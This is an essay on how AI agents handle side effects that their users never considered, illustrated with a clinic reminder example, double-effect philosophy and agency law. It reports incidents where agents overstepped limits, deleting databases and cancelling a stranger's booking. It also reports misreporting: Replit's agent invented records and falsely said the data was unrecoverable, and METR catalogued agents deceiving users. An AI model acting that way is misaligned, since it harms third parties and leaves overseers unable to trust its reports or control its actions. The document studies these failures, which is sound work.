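# Side effects an AI agent foresees that its human principal does not

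## When an agent sees a consequence its user has not thought of

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on somebody's behalf, such as sending messages, changing settings or moving records. Its principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it follows, which in most products means the user. Instructions are short and actions have many consequences, so an agent that does exactly what its principal asked will usually cause side effects as well. A side effect is a consequence of carrying out a task that is neither the task's goal nor a means to it.

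Much of the research on side effects concerns machines that know too little. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) give examples such as a driverless car that soaks pedestrians by driving through puddles without slowing down, and a robot vacuum cleaner that ran over animal mess and spread it round the house. But an agent can also foresee a side effect that its principal has not thought about, which is called an unconsidered effect. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise raised this possibility in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* for planning programs that learn their model of the world from data. Such a program's model may be far more detailed than the one its user has in mind when setting the goal.

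### The clinic

Suppose a clinic manager tells an agent to move all appointment reminders to a cheaper text service by Friday, which would save $400 a month. While preparing the change, the agent works out that the new service cannot reach landlines, so 60 patients will get no reminder and about 6 a month will miss appointments they would have kept. The manager does not know that the old service phones landlines. Moving everyone except those 60 would still save $320 a month, so keeping their reminders costs $80 a month, or about $13 for each missed appointment it prevents.

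Klassen and colleagues list six situations in which people set goals that leave out something they care about, and two of them are relevant to the manager. A person may not know that a side effect is possible, like someone who sends a robot across a room without thinking of the vase in its path. Or she may expect the system to fill the gaps with common sense, as a human colleague would. Zhang, Durfee and Singh also start from a user who lacks the foresight to list every feature of the world their planner may change, and the planner asks her about them. The manager is unaware of the landlines, and she may well also expect the agent to use common sense. The agent cannot tell from her words how much weight she put on "all".

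The agent has four ways to respond. One is to simply go ahead. On Friday every reminder moves, and the manager gets the saving she wanted. Over the following weeks a few more slots in the calendar are empty, and she may never connect them with the change.

The agent can tell her and continue without waiting for an answer. It moves all the reminders and sends her a note about the 60 patients. If she reads it that afternoon, she can put those patients back on the old service before anybody misses anything. If the note goes unread under forty other emails, the patients are no better off than if the agent had said nothing.

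The agent can defer to its user by asking her and letting her answer decide whether it acts. The old service keeps running in the meantime, so no patient loses a reminder. But if she is away until Tuesday, the deadline passes, and each day of waiting costs the clinic about $13 in savings. The agent could move everyone else on time and hold back only the 60 patients until she replies.

Or it can leave the 60 patients on the old service. This is restraint, doing the task in a way that avoids the unconsidered effect. The patients keep their reminders and the clinic saves $320. But she said "all", and the agent has committed $80 a month of the clinic's money on a judgement she has not seen. She may have had a reason for dropping the old company that the agent doesn't know. Unless the agent tells her what it did, the next invoice from that company will be a small unconsidered effect too.

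How these four responses compare depends a good deal on the side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by severity, reversibility and avoidability, among other properties. The clinic can reverse the switch in a day, but it cannot give a patient back an appointment that has passed. The harm is moderate and easy to avoid. If the appointment were for a life-saving infusion instead of a routine check-up, or if there were no way to keep the old service, the responses would compare quite differently.

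### Intended, accepted, never considered

The manager ordered the switch, but that does not mean the manager accepted whatever came with it. Philosophers of action have worked out in some detail what accepting a consequence involves, and the manager has not done what they describe.

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff tests whether someone intends an effect by asking whether the action would have failed without it. Duff's example is Barrett, who set off a bomb against a prison wall to free his Fenian friends and killed twelve people living nearby. Barrett's plan would have gone no worse if nobody had died, so he did not intend the deaths, even if he expected them. At the clinic, the manager's goal is the saving, and the new service is her means. Her plan would also go no worse if all 60 patients turned up without a reminder, so nobody intends the missed appointments.

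A person can also foresee an effect, not intend it, and accept it. Bratman (1987) imagines a Strategic Bomber who intends to destroy a munitions plant and knows that he will also kill the children in the school next to it. In the passage, which Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* quotes, the bomber expects the children's deaths as a side effect. He has worried about them a great deal and decided to bomb the plant anyway, because he has concluded that the gain to the war effort outweighs their deaths.

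Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, explains what facing a drawback involves. On Bratman's account, someone who is deliberating builds a scenario for each option, with its means and side effects, then chooses one scenario as a whole while perhaps intending only part of it. Rozeboom agrees that the choice covers the whole scenario, because a decision has to settle what to do, and that stays unsettled while the person is unwilling to accept some drawback of the option. Deciding therefore involves becoming willing to accept the drawbacks she foresees. Rozeboom calls this attitude "deliberate toleration", a term borrowed from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, and likens it to consent. Believing that the drawback will occur is not enough. Rozeboom describes a father who cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides on the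 interview but merely predicts that he will not collect the child, so he has not really made up his mind.

The manager has done less than the father, who at least knew about the child. When she chose the cheaper service, she was thinking about the saving, the deadline and perhaps a week of early problems, but not about landlines. She has neither accepted nor refused the missed appointments, because she never considered them. Her instruction is therefore very weak evidence of how she would weigh six missed appointments.

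Even broad definitions of intention don't cover a user who has not thought of a consequence. Jeremy Bentham held that people "obliquely" intend consequences they expect but don't aim at, yet in the definition Duff quotes, the consequence still had to be "in contemplation". Proposed definitions of intention for machines have a similar limit. The criteria in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) include awareness and exclude results the agent did not foresee. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention depends on the agent's own beliefs about what causes what.

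People often accept the consequences of a decision without considering each one. Anyone who has changed a supplier knows that something will go wrong, and the manager presumably accepted that in advance. But she accepted the kinds of trouble she could picture, and it is a stretch to include the loss of a service she did not know her patients had.

Rozeboom points out that someone who discovers a serious drawback only after deciding may reasonably reconsider. Once the agent tells the manager about the landlines, she can accept the effect, call off the switch or pay the $80. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that users may accept a system as it is when they learn that it has an unavoidable side effect. Here the clinic can avoid the effect, so the manager has a real choice.

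Unlike its user, the agent foresees the side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a man who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. He does not intend to harm the household, but he poisons them intentionally. If his employer does not know about the poison, then nobody with authority has knowingly decided that the household should bear this harm. Whether or not words like "intentionally" apply to software, an agent that goes ahead at the clinic also causes a side effect that nobody with authority has knowingly approved, though on a smaller scale.

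Not every side effect an agent foresees is worth telling the principal about. The agent also foresees that the reminders will come from a new number and that the old company will lose a customer. Duff separates side effects that give a reason against an action from those that give no reason either way, such as the marks somebody leaves in the snow by crossing a lawn. Sorting effects into these two groups takes moral judgement, and people disagree about it. An examiner who fails a bad thesis may say that the student's ruined career is not an examiner's concern, while others will say that it is. An agent that picks out the landlines and ignores the new number has made a judgement of this kind. Remote risks, effects the principal knows about and tolerates, and malicious requests are outside this subject.

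### Double effect

The difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it carries moral weight in the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas on self-defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The usual statement sets four conditions:

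- the act itself is good or at least indifferent;
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

An agent that goes ahead at the clinic seems to meet most of these conditions. Changing a supplier is morally neutral, and neither the agent nor the manager wants anyone to miss an appointment. The condition about means is harder to judge, because $80 of the $400 comes from no longer serving those 60 patients, and one might say that dropping them is how the clinic saves the money. Some harms are so close to the means that it is hard to call them side effects, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. On Duff's test the missed appointments are still a side effect, since the clinic would save the same $80 if all 60 patients came unprompted.

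Proportion is harder to satisfy. The amount to weigh against the six missed appointments is $80 a month rather than $400, because plausible versions of the doctrine also require the person to minimise the foreseen harm and look for less harmful alternatives, and one is available here. The doctrine does not excuse a harm merely because it was foreseen but not intended.

Di Nucci doubts that the doctrine is needed even to explain the bombing cases. Suppose that Strategic Bomber and Terror Bomber, who kills the children to demoralise the enemy, both believe that either method would weaken the enemy. Then Terror Bomber acts wrongly because he breaks a simpler duty not to choose the deadly one of two options that serve the goal, other things being equal. That duty would settle the clinic case if keeping the 60 on the old service cost nothing. It costs $80 a month, so somebody has to decide whether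 the reminders are worth it.

Double effect does not say who should weigh a foreseen harm. In the standard examples, the person who foresees the harm also weighs it. Di Nucci describes a pilot who bombs the factory under orders, but the people who brief her tell her about the likely civilian deaths. At the clinic, the agent would have to tell its user about the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect makes a related point about end-of-life care, where the consent of the patient, or of someone who speaks for the patient, does not fit naturally into the doctor's weighing of harms and benefits. An agent could weigh these correctly and still not have anyone's agreement.

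### A cost that falls only on the principal

A variant of the example changes who bears the side effect. Suppose the new service reaches every phone, landlines included, but ending the old contract early triggers a $500 fee that the manager has never thought about. The agent can still end the contract and say nothing, end it and tell her, ask first, or leave it in place until the fee no longer applies.

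The saving covers the fee in a little over five weeks, so the agent could reasonably guess that she would approve, but she has not accepted the fee any more than she had accepted the missed appointments. Her agreement could settle more in the case of the fee. The $500 comes out of a budget that she manages for the clinic, and once she knows about the fee and agrees to it, it is hard to see who else could object. The 60 patients are third parties, meaning that the action affects them but they gave the agent no instructions. If she agrees to the missed appointments, she agrees to a harm that will fall on them.

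## Whether present AI agents foresee side effects, and what they do then

Before changing anything, the agent at the clinic worked out that 60 patients would lose their reminders, and then it had to choose a response. Real agents may fail to predict a side effect, or predict it and carry on anyway. They may also leave it out of their final report. From the evidence of 2025 and 2026, researchers know a fair amount about how often agents carry on when something is visibly wrong, less about what agents can predict, and very little about what an agent foresaw in any particular incident.

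An agent foresees an effect only if it predicts the effect before acting. Explaining afterwards what went wrong is much easier, and it is weak evidence of what the agent expected.

### Predicting the effects of an action

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to predict what comes next. Researchers disagree about whether an LLM contains a model of the world in which it can try out an action before taking it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that LLMs of the usual kind inherently lack one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides, but most of it concerns spatial reasoning, and an LLM could reason poorly about space and still know that an old landline cannot receive a text message.

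An agent can foresee some side effects with only that sort of knowledge, but others depend on what people will do. The clinic's agent can look up which phones the new service reaches, but its estimate of six missed appointments is a guess about how well 60 people remember things. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested LLMs on settings in which several parties act at once. The models' errors accumulated as they predicted further ahead, and they misjudged the effects of actions that nobody had taken. Models with extra training on the task did far better on such actions, but only when they were also told what the other parties would do, which an agent rarely knows.

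The same researchers used the board game Diplomacy, in which players move simultaneously, to see whether an LLM could help an agent plan. The agent played each game in the real game engine and also inside an LLM that stood in for the engine. The researchers then replayed the orders from the LLM's version in the real one. Plans looked more successful inside the LLM than they turned out to be. If that carries over to ordinary tasks, which is far from certain, an agent that rehearses a plan in this way will tend to underrate what could go wrong. (How well AI systems forecast world events is a different question, because there the system does not cause what it predicts.)

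Better foresight may not by itself make an agent more careful, because even a good prediction may not change what it does. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studies safeguards that simulate the outcome of a proposed action, look for harm, and feed the result back into the agent's decision. Their effect on safety was inconsistent, and unreliable predictions explained only part of this. The paper calls the rest a "prediction-to-action gap", where a reliable prediction is available but the agent's next decision does not take it into account. The gap could be larger or smaller when the agent predicts the harm unprompted instead of being warned by a safeguard.

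### Going on, stopping or asking

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested computer-use agents, which operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard, for "blind goal-directedness". This is a tendency to pursue the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a realistic Ubuntu desktop, and the agents had at most 15 steps for each.

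In 30 of the tasks, the instruction is harmless but the agent comes across something that makes it harmful to carry out. One task asks the agent to copy the text of a file into a comment on somebody's post, and the file contains a death threat. Another asks it to share agenda notes with colleagues, and the document also contains private notes. This is much like the clinic case, because a user who asks for it has probably forgotten that the private notes are there. Another 30 tasks are ambiguous. For example, one asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder holds two scripts. Agents often guessed from the names and ran one that deleted every file. The remaining 30 are contradictory or impossible, such as an instruction to protect confidential files by giving everybody full access to them.

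Another LLM judged from each run whether the agent had set out to take the undesired action and whether it had completed it. Averaged over nine models, the agents set out to take it in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of setting out, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 95.5%. GPT-5, at 85.5%, did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Two small models set out to take the undesired action in well over 80% of tasks but completed it in only about a fifth, so they were safer mainly because they were less capable of completing it.

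These figures do not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves and refined them in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour. On 48 runs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge caught every case they had flagged, but about one in eleven of its own flags was wrong. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

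It is also hard to tell from the rates whether an agent failed to notice a problem or noticed it and continued. There are signs of both. Shayegani and colleagues say that an agent would refuse to post the threat if the words were in the instruction itself, so the model can evidently recognise the harm but does not react to it when the words are in a file. In other runs the agent did not follow its own reasoning, or it justified an undesired action by saying that the user had asked for it. An agent that gives this justification has presumably noticed a problem with the action.

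Shayegani and colleagues also tried telling the agents to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect before acting. Both instructions lowered the rates but left a substantial risk, so failing to stop and think may not be the only reason the agents carried on.

The ambiguous tasks come closest to testing whether agents ask, although the benchmark provides nobody to ask. The agents went ahead on their own assumptions in 74.0% of these tasks and completed the undesired action in 42.6%. A sensible assistant who found two scripts would open both or ask which one the user meant. An agent in the benchmark can only click, type, declare the task finished or declare that it has failed, so the 74.0% measures how often agents guess when they could stop. An agent that could send a question and get a reply within a minute might behave quite differently.

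Agents in commercial products do ask for permission, though often because a rule requires it. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that the better tools ask users to confirm individual commands, whereas consequences build up over a sequence. A user could approve 47 operations without learning their combined effect. Such an agent would ask the clinic manager for permission to edit the reminder settings without mentioning landlines. She could read every request carefully and still not know about the 60 patients.

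A permission setting can also stop an agent from checking with its user. In September 2026, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address, as Mint reported. The reviewer had set the permission to "Always" but thought Muse would still check with him about offers. A researcher at Meta had earlier used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act through a person's accounts. She told her agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent kept deleting messages while she sent stop commands from her phone.

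There is a little evidence that newer models hold back more. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models believed the targets were part of the test. According to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), Anthropic's latest model stopped attacking once it realised it was on the open internet, while an older one continued in some instances after seeing evidence that the targets were real. The evidence is limited to a handful of runs described by the company that makes the models, but this is a rare case in which two agents apparently had similar information about who would be harmed and responded differently.

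### What agents report afterwards

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collects cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 so far and scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Of the 44, 25 have elements of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

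This does not mean that agents deceive their users in more than half of all incidents. METR selected 18 of the cases from its own evaluations as the most interesting of more than 100 in which a model had cheated. Another 24 came from public documents and two from anonymous companies. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models: 13 concern Claude Mythos Preview, seven Claude Opus 4.7 and one Claude Opus 4.6. The other three come from an OpenAI blog post. The imbalance probably reflects which company publishes such details more than whose models behave worse. Claude Opus 4.7 also did part of the scoring, a possible conflict of interest because seven of the incidents are its own.

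METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found more generally that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish the task or appear to have finished it. This finding is more about difficulty than side effects. Moving reminders to a new service isn't hard, and an agent that succeeds at it has no failure to hide.

Leaving out a side effect is also different from most of what METR calls deception, whose examples include lying to users, discouraging them from investigating falsehoods and erasing evidence. Suppose the clinic's agent reports that all appointment reminders now go through the new service. The report is true, but the manager still does not know about the landlines. Collections of incidents are likely to miss omissions like this, because nobody complains about an effect they have not noticed.

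An agent can also admit what it did but misreport whether the damage can be repaired. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database that a founder's business was using. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes its admission that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze". Huang adds that the agent invented four thousand user records to cover the damage and falsely told the founder that nobody could recover the data. Correct information about recovery would have helped him more than the confession did.

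### The gym booking

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products, asked his OpenClaw agent to book his gym classes. He described what happened in a blog post, and ABC News in Australia brought the case to wide attention in August. Bird said the agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent found that the gym's booking software did not enforce its own limits, and it told Bird that it could book classes months further ahead than the rules allowed. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked about moving up. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, it told Bird, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The cancellation had gone through, and Bird was now third. When he asked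 the agent to put the person back, it replied that it could not and that it should have been more careful.

The agent must have known that a successful cancellation would remove somebody, because that is all a cancellation does. But it described the attempt as a test, and it may have expected the system to refuse. If so, it risked harming somebody without predicting that it would. It mentioned that the removal was permanent only after Bird asked for a reversal. Its apology doesn't show whether it had known this all along, had assumed that it could add the person again, or had never considered the question.

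Strictly speaking, the removal was the agent's means rather than a side effect on Duff's test, because Bird would have stayed fourth if nobody ahead of him had left. The stranger's lost chance of a place in the class was a side effect, because Bird would still have moved up if the stranger had got into the class some other way. The removal and the loss are so closely linked that the label matters little here, though it matters more in other incidents.

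What Bird could have expected depends on what he asked, and the accounts differ. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up. In most other accounts, he asked whether it could. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor, told Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* that the agent had interpreted the goal literally, but if he asked a question, the literal response would have been to answer it. Even if he gave an instruction, he could reasonably have expected the agent to try only what a gym member might try, such as watching for cancellations or writing to the gym. A columnist argues similarly in TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* that people know a request for a place in a class does not mean removing somebody else from the list.

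On the other hand, Bird could have foreseen that moving up a queue would put someone else behind him. When he asked the agent for more, he also already knew that it had found a way past the gym's booking limits, which should have made him more wary. But that does not mean he agreed that a stranger should lose their reservation, and he says he never intended it, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which republished a BBC report. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, similarly describes the removal as an unintended way of achieving what he had asked for, which he had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse (ASD, 2026).

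The agent did well to tell Bird at once, and plainly, what it had done. But by then the harm was done, and nothing suggests that anyone told the person it had removed. If it had asked Bird first, he would presumably have said no, and with the class still some days away, waiting for his answer would have caused almost no trouble.

All of this comes from Bird's own account of a chat. He has since deleted his blog post and declined to be interviewed by the BBC, and Information Age reports a good deal of public scepticism, partly because he sells AI for a living. The retellings also differ slightly. In International Business Times UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, Bird takes over first place, whereas the message that others quote moves him from fourth to third. The case is plausible, but its details are weak evidence.

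### Sorting the incidents

Wang and colleagues reviewed 3,754 records in two public databases and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent's dealings with people broke down. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. In 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In 38, the user could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do. Only 242 of the 695 involved agents that took the lead, and most of the rest involved chatbots and other systems that people direct step by step. Wang and colleagues note that the counts reflect what people reported publicly, not how often each failure happens.

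The taxonomy was not designed to answer questions about foresight. It is based on observable evidence in the source reports, not on inferred intentions or mental states. This is sensible, but it puts an agent that predicted a harm in the same category as one that caused it unknowingly. Telling them apart requires going back to individual cases.

Some side effects look like accidents. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page lists two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, an agent got a file path wrong and began deleting a user's entire home folder before he stopped it. In the other, an engineer asked for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then cleaned up after them, which emptied a table in his live database because the test database's address pointed there. In both, the agent seems to have been wrong about what it was deleting, so it could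 not have foreseen the loss. The same is probably true of Google's Antigravity agent, which set out to clear one project's cache and, according to Wang and colleagues, deleted an entire drive partition.

More often, outsiders can't tell whether the agent foresaw the side effect. Huang describes how Amazon's coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment and caused a 13-hour outage. It evidently meant to delete the environment, but it may have expected to have it running again within minutes. Wang and colleagues describe how Claude Cowork, while tidying a user's desktop, removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. It may have taken the folder for clutter, or it may not have opened it. They also describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, only for it to buy a dozen for about $31. It almost certainly expected the charge, but it may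 have thought he wanted the eggs. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) describes a software engineer's agent that sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. That sounds like a malfunction, but the report doesn't establish the cause. It is also unclear what the agents foresaw in the Replit deletion, the Muse sale and the emptied inbox.

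Only two of these twelve incidents show any real sign of foresight: the gym booking, and the one in which an older Claude model kept attacking after encountering evidence that its targets were real. Twelve well-publicised incidents are not a representative sample, so the proportion means little. Incident databases would also be less likely to include an agent that foresaw a harm and kept quiet than one that deleted something and admitted it.

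METR's collection has dozens of cases in which an agent knowingly overreached, but an agent can know that it is breaking a rule without foreseeing a particular harm. METR's examples of overreach, such as using resources the agent was not meant to use, are mostly ways of getting the task done. An agent that cheats on a test may know that the testers would object even though there is no side effect for it to foresee.

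### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Where this text survives, it is the best evidence of what an agent expected, because the model wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. If Bird's agent had written that the booking system would probably reject the cancellation, the removal would look like a reckless test. A note that the person would lose their place for good would show that the agent foresaw the harm and went ahead. The messages it sent him later can't show what it expected, because by then it had the outcome and his complaint to work from and could produce a fitting apology either way.

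METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks and could not carry out long chains of reasoning without it. This makes reading their reasoning a promising way to catch misbehaviour. It helps less with simple predictions, such as that a cancellation will remove somebody, because these take a single step that a model may never write down. A transcript can therefore show that an agent foresaw an effect, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that it did not.

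Outsiders seldom have the transcripts. METR notes that the public material on an incident often contains very little information, and that METR cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or did not report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to look into why agents misbehave. With enough access, investigators could restart the model many times from the moment before it acted and ask it what it expects to happen, which is impossible with a human witness. That would show what the model was able to predict, though the question might prompt a thought that was absent from the original run.

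## Whether an instruction covers an effect its author never considered

Suppose the clinic's agent wrote out its reasoning, and the transcript shows that it predicted the six missed appointments on Wednesday and moved every reminder on Friday anyway. We would then know what the agent foresaw, but not whether the manager's instruction gave it permission to go ahead.

An agent's mandate is what the instruction and its context authorize it to do and to cause. The manager told the agent to move all the reminders by Friday and said nothing about landlines, so the mandate depends on how the agent reads her silence. On a permissive reading, the agent may cause anything she has not forbidden, and the 60 patients lose their reminders. On a hypothetical reading, it may cause whatever she would accept if she knew, so it has to work out what she would say about $80 and six appointments. On a strict reading,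 it may cause only what she has actually accepted. She has not accepted the loss of the landline reminders, so those patients stay on the old service until she does.

### Anything she has not forbidden

The permissive reading has practical advantages. The manager can predict from her own words what the agent will do, and she can add a restriction whenever she wants one. The agent never overrules her because of a guess about what she really wants.

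People who give instructions leave out most of what they would forbid. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines being asked to show some children a game and teaching them to gamble with dice. The person who asked objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order, and the speaker need not have. Likewise, if the new company offered the clinic's agent a discount in exchange for the patients' phone numbers and dates of birth, nothing in the manager's instruction would rule out accepting.

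A defender can reply that the law, the clinic's policies and the developer's own rules already forbid many things the manager doesn't mention, such as selling patient data. Real products do rely partly on such rules. But the clinic has no rule about landlines because nobody there, including the manager, thought of them.

Silence can also be evidence. If the manager would normally mention an effect she objected to, her silence suggests that she doesn't object. Before the agent takes her silence into account, let p be the chance that she objects and q the chance that she would have said so if she did. After her silence, the chance that she objects is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). With p at 50% and q at 90%, it falls to about 9%. But if she has never thought of the effect, she will be silent whether or not she would object to it, so q is zero and the chance stays at 50%. The permissive reading is therefore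 fairly safe for effects that the principal has in mind, but unreliable for those she has not considered.

Finally, the defender might say that people who delegate carelessly should live with the results. This is reasonable for the $500 contract fee, which comes out of the manager's own budget, but much less so for the missed appointments, because the patients did not delegate anything.

### What she would accept if she knew

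The hypothetical reading is closer to how people treat a trusted colleague. It rules out the dice and the sale of phone numbers without anyone having to list them, and it lets the agent ignore the change in the sender's number, since no manager would care about it.

The difficulty is deciding what she knows in the imagined conversation. Suppose she would pay up to $40 to prevent a missed appointment, so six missed appointments count as a $240 loss. If she believes she must move everybody or nobody, she accepts the switch because it saves $400. If she knows she can leave the 60 patients where they are, she refuses to move them because that would save only $80 for the same $240 loss. So whether she "would accept" the missed appointments depends on whether the agent imagines her knowing about the alternative.

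More facts could change the answer again. She might learn that most of the 60 have relatives who remind them, or that the old company is about to close its phone service anyway. There is no obvious point to stop adding facts until she knows everything, and it is hard to say what a manager who knew everything would want, or why her wishes should bind the real manager.

A sensible defender limits the imagined knowledge to relevant facts the agent has or could easily find out. This usually gives the question a definite answer. It also means that two agents with identical instructions can have different mandates because one of them has looked up the phone numbers. People accept this in ordinary life, though it sounds odd. A courier who leaves a parcel on a doorstep all weekend does wrong if he knows it contains a live animal, but not if he has no way of knowing.

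The agent also has to predict her answer. It is a poor judge of its own permission, because an agent built to finish tasks has a reason to conclude that she would say yes. In tests by Shayegani and colleagues, some agents justified undesired actions by saying that the user had asked for them. An agent could just as conveniently claim that she would have agreed, which is harder for her to check.

Even a correct prediction that the principal would have agreed may not be enough. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, criticising John Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973), wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines owning a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100, and on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not make it fair to force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.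 The hypothetical reading is less unfair because it imagines an informed agreement rather than an ignorant one, but it still relies on a decision that the person never made.

Defenders answer that the manager did make a decision when she gave the instruction, and that imagining her reaction to the landlines is a way of finding out what she meant by it. This is convincing when the imagined answer narrows her words, as in Wittgenstein's example, because people rarely mean everything their words could cover. It is less convincing when the agent relies on her imagined approval to cause a harm she hasn't thought about. An agent could stop when it predicts that she would refuse, but not treat predicted approval as permission by itself. That is cautious, though the agent would have to ask about many things she would have approved at once.

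### Only what she has accepted

The strict reading protects the manager from such predictions, but taken literally it forbids nearly everything. Moving a single patient changes the number the reminder comes from, perhaps the time it arrives, and the old company's income. The manager has not individually accepted any of these effects, and a longer instruction would not fix this. The legal scholar Francis Lieber made this point in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839) with the example of a housekeeper who tells a servant to fetch some soupmeat. However many conditions she adds about the butcher, the money and the quality of the meat, she still relies on the servant to understand the rest.

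Leaving the 60 patients on the old service after Friday also has an effect the manager has not accepted, because the clinic pays another bill. The strict reading can therefore forbid both moving them and leaving them, unless we add a rule that the agent may always keep things as they are. One family of planning programs has a rule like this and treats every feature the user has not listed as locked.

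The usual defence is that people accept kinds of effect rather than each instance. Someone who agrees to change suppliers agrees to some disruption, which includes a new sender's number. But an effect belongs to many kinds at once. The loss of the landline reminders is an instance of both "some disruption for patients", which the manager probably accepted, and "some patients losing a service altogether", which she did not. The agent has to choose a description, and the natural way is to ask which one she would think fair. That brings back the hypothetical question that the strict reading was meant to avoid.

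A second defence restricts the rule to effects that matter. This helps a good deal in practice, since almost everyone would agree that the missed appointments matter and the sender's number does not. But some cases will be disputed, such as reminders that arrive at seven in the morning, and in those the agent is again judging what she would mind.

### The law of an agent's authority

Courts have long had to decide what an instruction to a human agent covers. In the United States, the standard summaries of their decisions are the Restatements, which are compiled by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 33 of the Second Restatement of Agency (1958) authorises an agent to do only what he can reasonably infer that the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated to him and the facts the agent knows or should know when he acts.

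This is a version of the hypothetical reading with two limits. The test is what the agent may reasonably infer, so an agent that makes a reasonable mistake about the principal's wishes still has authority. The inference must also take account of the facts the agent knows, including those the principal lacks. On Monday, before the clinic's agent has looked at any phone numbers, it may reasonably take "all" to mean everyone. Once it learns about the landlines on Wednesday, it can no longer easily infer from the same instruction that she wants 60 patients to receive nothing. The phrase "should know" also prevents an agent from keeping broad authority by not checking.

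The Second Restatement has a related rule for changes that happen after the instruction. Suppose an owner tells an agent to sell a field for $100,000, and the agent then hears that somebody has struck oil next door. His authority ends or is suspended if he should infer that the owner, knowing of the change, would no longer consent. The patients had their landlines all along, so nothing changed in their case, but the principal's ignorance raises the same problem. Suspension suits the AI agent's case because the manager can restore its authority with a one-line reply.

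Section 2.02 of the Third Restatement (2006) rewrote the test. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal's communications designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands those communications and objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by her words, that meaning governs. Otherwise, her words mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean, given the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty of loyalty.

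"Incidental" covers the harmless effects that trouble the strict reading. The new sender's number is incidental to moving the reminders, so the manager need not have approved it. Losing the landlines is a harder case, because she asked the agent to move everyone and the loss is arguably incidental to that. But a reasonable person in the agent's position would at least doubt that she meant to include it, since her objective was presumably to remind patients more cheaply, not to remind fewer of them, and the agent can achieve most of the saving without the loss.

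This doubt does not by itself authorize the agent to leave out the 60 patients. Agents also have a duty to follow lawful instructions, and she said "all". To keep paying the old company, the agent would have to infer that she wants that too. If it cannot reasonably infer either that she wants those patients included or that she wants to keep paying, the obvious step is to ask her. A human agent would usually have a legal duty to tell her about the landlines anyway.

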